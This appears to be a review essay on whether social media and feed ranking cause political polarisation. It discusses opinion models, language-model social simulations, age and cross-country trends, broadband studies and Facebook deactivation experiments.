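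Many of the models also assume that users engage most with posts they agree with. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) defines a user's satisfaction by how close a post is to the user's opinion. In its model, a recommender that maximises satisfaction leads content creators to form separate clusters of opinion. The paper proposes a recommender that takes account of the user's wider social network, which reduces clustering but also lowers satisfaction. In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025), echo chambers grow when recommendations become more accurate or confirmation bias becomes stronger.

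Such models represent the filter bubble argument better than the provocation argument. A model in which opponents can only persuade people or be ignored cannot represent posts that make people angrier at the other side. It therefore cannot test whether bias and ranking combine to produce affective polarisation, although experiments on real feeds have found some of their clearest effects on this kind of polarisation.

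Few of these assumptions come from measurements of real users. Dandekar and colleagues prove what follows from each value of b but do not estimate b for anyone. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* describes theoretical and empirical research on recommenders as only loosely connected. One difficulty is that researchers must separate users' choices from the platform's influence to set a model's parameters, but they often turn to models because they cannot make that separation in the data.

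### Do language models behave like people?

In simulations with language models, nobody has to write a rule for how opinions change, but the modeller still writes the instructions, and the results can depend on them. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites research by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of language models drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, and work by Piao and colleagues in which polarisation emerged among thousands of language models. If simulated users are biased only when instructed to be, their behaviour cannot show whether polarisation among real people depends on bias.

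Apparently trivial details of a simulation might also affect its results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes varying such details before drawing conclusions about society. Its example is a network of 100 simulated users who discuss whether governments should regulate AI but never change their minds. The researchers vary how many posts users see, how much they remember and how often they act, and check whether the echo chambers change. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) also varies how the program presents each user's personality while keeping the information the same. If a change like that alters the echo chamber, the original result depended partly on how the program was written.

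Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and got the same broad patterns, which is reassuring, but individual runs varied. In one of the five runs of the unmodified platform, the index of partisan clustering was −0.74, the same as the average after the most successful change. The correlation between partisanship and followers was 0.01 in that run and between 0.12 and 0.14 in the others. With only five runs of each version, small improvements could be due to chance.

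Comparisons with human experiments are a better check. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users real posts from X and tested ways of increasing their exposure to reliable news. Adding news increased engagement with it, and the effect relative to the amount added was similar to that in a comparable study of people. Moving news higher in the feed worked better. The similarity to the human study is encouraging for predicting immediate reactions to a post, but it does not show that simulated users change their opinions over months as people do.

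Researchers can also put real people into a simulated network, which lets them control the feed without having to simulate the person reading it. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) did this with language models playing the other users. Participants who saw polarised exchanges responded more emotionally and identified more strongly with their own group. Biased recommendations combined with polarised content to skew what people engaged with, which is some evidence that the two interact in real people. Researchers could test whether biased users and ranking need each other by measuring participants' bias beforehand, randomly assigning the ranking, and tracking both opinions and feelings for several months. The ranking should affect the most biased people most if the two causes amplify each other, but those people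 should become more extreme on any feed if strong bias is enough by itself.

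## How much of long-run polarisation social media can explain

Experiments on feeds have lasted from a few minutes to a few months, but affective polarisation in the United States has been growing for more than forty years. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) reports that the average partisan felt 27 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other in 1978, and 56 degrees warmer in 2020.

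The economist Matthew Gentzkow pointed out in *Academic Keynote Matthew Gentzkow*, a talk published by the Technology Policy Institute, that the long-run rise in polarisation began before social media existed. Researchers estimate how much social media has added to it by comparing people, regions and countries that took up the internet to different degrees.

### Older Americans polarised faster

*Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) found that polarisation rose faster among older Americans than among the young. If social media were the main cause, it should have risen fastest among the young, who use social media more. In 2012 about 80 per cent of American adults under 40 used social media, compared with less than 20 per cent of those aged 75 and over. The study measured polarisation with an index of nine measures from the American National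 Election Study, including thermometer ratings, positions on issues and how often people vote for the same party for president and Congress.

| Change from 1996 to 2012 | Aged 18–39 | Aged 65 and over | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of nine measures (1996 average = 1) | +0.05 | +0.32 | +0.38 |
| Thermometer gap between own party and other party | +2.4° | +6.8° | +7.5° |
| Correlation between party and positions on issues | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.16 |

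The age difference is clear for issues, but for the thermometer gap it could easily be due to chance, so the study is weaker evidence about affective polarisation than the index suggests. A later version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), used eight measures and estimated that the internet explained a small share of the recent growth.

The data also stop in 2012, four years before Twitter introduced personalised ranking. They cannot show what ranked feeds did after that.

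Another objection is that social media may polarise people who never use them. Young activists might influence older relatives, or politicians and television channels might take more extreme positions to please an online audience. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Boxell and colleagues replied that such spillovers would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause. Spillovers that affected everybody equally would still leave young people more affected overall, because they would get the direct effect as well. To explain the age pattern, the spillovers would also have to affect older people more. They could do so through television, which older Americans watch more.

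Gentzkow told Klein (2017), a journalist at Vox, that the two main hypotheses for the rest of long-run polarisation were structural change, such as growing income inequality, and older media, particularly cable television and talk radio.

### Trends in twelve countries

Internet use has grown in every rich democracy, but when Boxell and colleagues combined 149 surveys from twelve countries, they found that affective polarisation had risen in six and fallen in the other six. The table shows the change in the thermometer gap in degrees per decade.

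| | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Switzerland | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| France | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 1.5 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| New Zealand | 1.4 | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | 6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | 0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
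| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Sceptics usually cite the whole period, over which the countries' trends have little in common. The last two columns support their case less well, because in every country except Switzerland polarisation grew faster after 2000 than before, or fell more slowly. A cause that reached all these countries at about the same time, as the internet did, could produce that pattern.

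The pattern is only suggestive. Many of the figures come from a few surveys, and the change in trend was statistically significant only in the United States and Sweden. The year 2000 also predates Facebook and Twitter, and many other events, including the 2008 financial crisis, affected all twelve countries.

In the United States, the gap would have grown by about 6 degrees between 2000 and 2020 at the earlier rate, but the trend line rises by about 19. The extra 13 degrees, about half of the whole increase since 1978, are roughly the most that social media could explain, unless the older causes weakened after 2000. Social media's real share is probably much smaller, because the 13 degrees also include the effects of everything else that changed after 2000.

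### Parties, elites and cable news

In a 2020 draft of the cross-country paper, which covered nine countries, Boxell and colleagues thought the most likely causes were those more distinctive to the United States. They named the changing composition of the parties, growing racial divisions and the rise of partisan cable news. The parties changed most in the South, where they realigned after the civil rights era. Politicians' strategies partly caused that realignment, so voters' dislike of each other need not have come first.

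The researchers compared each of the twelve countries' trends in polarisation with its trends in possible causes. Polarisation among political elites had the clearest association with polarisation among voters. The association with the non-white share of the population narrowly missed statistical significance. Countries with more growth in 24-hour news channels tended to polarise more, but this could be due to chance. Inequality was one of Gentzkow's two hypotheses from 2017, but its growth, like growth in the share of people who get news online, had a weak or negative association with polarisation.

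Twelve countries are too few to settle the matter, as Boxell and colleagues acknowledge. Elites may also become more extreme because their voters do. *Are there still limits* (2018) found that measures of partisan prejudice and the gap between Americans' ratings of the two parties both stayed stable despite the hostile presidential campaign of 2016 and the discord after it. So hostile rhetoric from politicians does not automatically spread to voters, at least not within a year or two.

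The comparison between countries also assumes that the internet has similar effects everywhere. It might polarise people more in a country with two hostile parties than in one where several parties govern in coalitions. If so, it could be an important cause of polarisation in the United States even though Germany became less polarised.

### The effect of faster internet

People with broadband may differ from people without it in age, income and much else, so simply comparing their politics would mislead. *The Hostile Audience* (Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar, 2017) instead uses differences in state right-of-way laws, which affect how much it costs companies to lay cables under public land. States with looser laws had more broadband providers. The laws were not significantly related to a state's ideology, income or education level, or to how polarised its voters were in 2000. If the laws affected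 partisan hostility only through broadband, any extra hostility in states with looser laws must come from broadband.

The researchers combined the laws with surveys of about 115,000 partisans from 2004 and 2008. They measured hostility, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much better people rated their own party's presidential candidate than the other party's. If every state had adopted the loosest laws, average hostility would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.67. The effect was about the same for people with little interest in politics as for people with a lot.

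The researchers could compare only 48 states, and the laws had a fairly weak effect on the number of providers. But they got similar results when they instead used terrain, which matters because companies can lay cables more cheaply on flat ground. Combining the two methods, they estimated a difference of about 0.04 between the counties with the fewest and the most providers.

Yphtach Lelkes told VOA that broadband accounted for 1 or 2 points of a roughly 15-point rise in polarisation, or about a tenth. This is compatible with what Boxell and colleagues found, although people often cite the two studies against each other, because a cause can have a real effect and still explain only a small share of a trend.

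Lelkes and colleagues think broadband increased hostility mainly by leading people to read more news. Suppose somebody reads ten articles a week from their own side and five from the other, a surplus of five. If a faster connection doubles their reading, the surplus becomes ten, even though their tastes haven't changed. Browsing records from 2004 fit this account, because households with broadband viewed about twice as much partisan news as those with dial-up. This process doesn't require a ranking algorithm, and few people had a ranked feed in 2004. The study is good evidence that the internet increased hostility a little, but it does not show that recommendations did.

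### Established and emerging democracies

The largest review of the subject reaches a gloomier conclusion about social media. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics. A clear majority of those on polarisation linked greater use of digital media to greater polarisation. Only 24 of the 496 had designs that could establish causes, and most of the few that dealt with polarisation found the same relationship. Levy's Facebook experiment, in which following opposing news outlets reduced hostility, was an exception.

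In established democracies, researchers linked digital media to falling trust in institutions, more populism and more polarisation. In emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, they more often found benefits, such as greater political participation and better access to information.

Some of this contrast may come from what researchers chose to study in each place. It also depends on what counts as harm. Studies in Asia have found that unrestricted internet access can lower trust in an authoritarian government, which may benefit democracy.

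Local conditions mattered within regions too. Right-leaning digital media increased far-right votes more in southern Europe than in the north, where strong public broadcasters seem to have weakened the effect. In Russia, social media increased xenophobic violence only in places that already had strong nationalist feeling. In *Social Media Alone Isn’t Making Us More Intolerant*, Samet, Arriola and Matanock (2025) use the case of Myanmar, where Facebook arrived abruptly during a political transition, to question whether social media can increase intolerance by themselves.

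Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the reviewers, told the University of Bristol that social media use "causes increased polarisation" in mature democracies. The review supports the direction of this effect but provides little evidence of its size, because it counts how many studies point each way and gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

The count may also be skewed. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found few null results and suspected that researchers had left some unpublished, but their appeal for unpublished work yielded nothing usable. Only 13 of the 354 associations in the main analysis were preregistered. The search ended in September 2021, before the null results from Meta's election experiments appeared. Because the review defined "digital media" to include everything from having an internet connection to seeing particular posts, its results don't separate the effect of ranking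 from the effect of being online.

### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to leave the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left watched more television alone, spent more time with friends and family, and reported being happier. They also knew less about the news. Their issue polarisation fell but their affective polarisation did not fall significantly, which is the reverse of what we would expect from the provocation argument.

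Two years later, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reported a far larger experiment, run as part of the Meta project with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so that both groups experienced leaving. The effects on issue and affective polarisation were precisely estimated and close to zero on both platforms.

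The 2020 result deserves more weight because its Facebook sample was more than ten times as large as that of any earlier experiment of this kind. The 2018 result could still be right, because during the 2020 presidential election people may have seen so much politics elsewhere that leaving one platform made little difference.

The participants were also unusual, because only about 53,000 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate their accounts. The timing of the survey may also have hidden some of the effect. Meta restored the accounts on 4 November, the day the first survey after the election opened, and people could answer it until 18 November. Some may have been back on Facebook for up to two weeks when they answered, during a dispute over the election result.

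Leaving Facebook can even make attitudes worse. In *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues (2021) asked users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left reported lower regard for other ethnic groups than those who stayed. Ašimović told the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics that deactivation is no cure for ethnic polarisation, especially where people have little chance of positive contact with other groups offline. In an ethnically uniform town, Facebook may be one of the few places to meet people from other groups.

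Tech Policy Press notes that the study had only about 350 participants, so this result calls for caution. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker repeated the experiment in Cyprus and could not reproduce the main effect (*Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*, 2023). Together, the two studies give little reason to think that leaving Facebook improves ethnic relations, and only weak evidence that it harms them.

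### What leaving reveals about the algorithm

Somebody who leaves Facebook loses the ranking algorithm, but also their friends' posts, their groups, the advertisements and the time they spent there. When leaving reduces polarisation, as it did in 2018, any of these changes could be responsible. What people do instead also matters, because watching partisan cable news could cancel the benefit of leaving Facebook.

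A null result from leaving Facebook could also mean that opposing effects cancelled out. If ranking made people 2 degrees more hostile and contact with varied acquaintances made them 2 degrees less hostile, leaving would not change their hostility, but a better algorithm would still reduce it. The Meta experiment that removed ranking while people stayed on the platform did not detect a change in polarisation either, which makes this explanation less likely. Together, the two experiments suggest that Facebook's ranking had little direct effect on its users' political attitudes over those few weeks in 2020.

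### Effects that reach everybody

Both experiments could have found no effect even if Facebook had polarised the whole country. Suppose that without any social media, partisans would rate their own party 40 degrees above the other. A platform leads politicians and journalists to write more angrily, which adds 6 degrees for everybody, including people who have never used it. Reading the platform adds 1 more degree for its users. An experiment that pays some users to leave compares a gap of 47 degrees with one of 46 and finds an effect of 1 degree, although the platform's full effect on its users is 7 degrees.

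Comparisons between age groups and between counties miss the effect that social media has on everyone through politicians, because older people and people with slow connections hear the same politicians as everyone else. Comparisons between countries can include this shared effect, but twelve countries differ in too many other ways to isolate it. Almost all the best evidence therefore concerns the part of the effect that differs between individuals.

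The missing part need not be harmful. If everyone left a platform at once, they might see more of their friends in person, or all move to a rival with a worse algorithm. Allcott and colleagues say only that removing Facebook or Instagram altogether could have broader effects on how people get information and what the media cover.

The best-developed argument that the missing part is large is that ranking by engagement changes what people write. Clementson describes such ranking as a selection environment, because writers learn from it which posts spread. If this is right, public debate could be seriously harmed even if the effects on individual readers are weak. However, Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure how much people's writing has changed.

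William Brady and colleagues made the closest measurements, finding that Twitter users expressed more outrage after getting more likes and shares for it. This supports the claim that people learn from rewards, but it does not show how much of the reward came from ranking, since an outraged post would probably get plenty of likes in a chronological feed too.

In Brady's later experiment on Bluesky, eight weeks with an engagement-ranked feed did not change how people posted. This is weak evidence against Clementson, because the experiment changed what participants read, but most of their own readers were presumably outside the study, so participants had little new reward for writing angrily. A proper test would randomly choose some politicians, change how far their posts spread depending on tone, and see whether they began to write differently.

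### Too short to matter, or too short to last

As with switching off ranking, a few weeks away may be too short to undo the effects of years on a platform. If people acquired some of their friends, party loyalties or opinions through Facebook and keep them after being paid to leave, the experiment doesn't measure that part of the platform's effect. The broadband study has less of this problem, because some counties had had better connections than others for years. The 2018 experiment caused a large and lasting drop in Facebook use, so a later survey of the same people could have measured the effect of a longer absence.

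Short experiments can also overstate long-run effects. People who have just left a platform or received a new feed may react strongly at first and then get used to the change. They also know that researchers are studying them. Allcott and colleagues designed their experiment to limit the influence of this knowledge but could not rule it out.

The long-run effect of a daily habit depends on how fast each day's effect fades. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* compared the same people at different times and linked Twitter use to a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarisation. People may open Twitter when they are already annoyed, but suppose the platform causes the whole rise, and that somebody uses it once a day. The effect then builds up to a limit:

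Long-run effect = effect of one day ÷ (1 − share of the effect that remains a day later)

If half of the effect remains after a day, the limit is 0.06 standard deviations, which is negligible. If 95 per cent remains, the limit is 0.6, more than half of the American increase since 1978. A small difference in how fast people calm down therefore matters more than the size of their immediate reaction, but few experiments measure how long the reaction lasts.

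In Coppock's persuasion experiments, between a third and a half of an article's effect on opinions remained after ten days. If hostility faded at the same steady rate, daily use would eventually add about 0.3 to 0.45 standard deviations, but more than nine-tenths of that would disappear within five weeks of leaving. People who left Facebook and Instagram for about that long in the 2020 experiment showed almost no change. Unless Twitter is more polarising than either of them, the hostility that people feel after a visit must mostly fade within a day or two, or the visit did not cause it.
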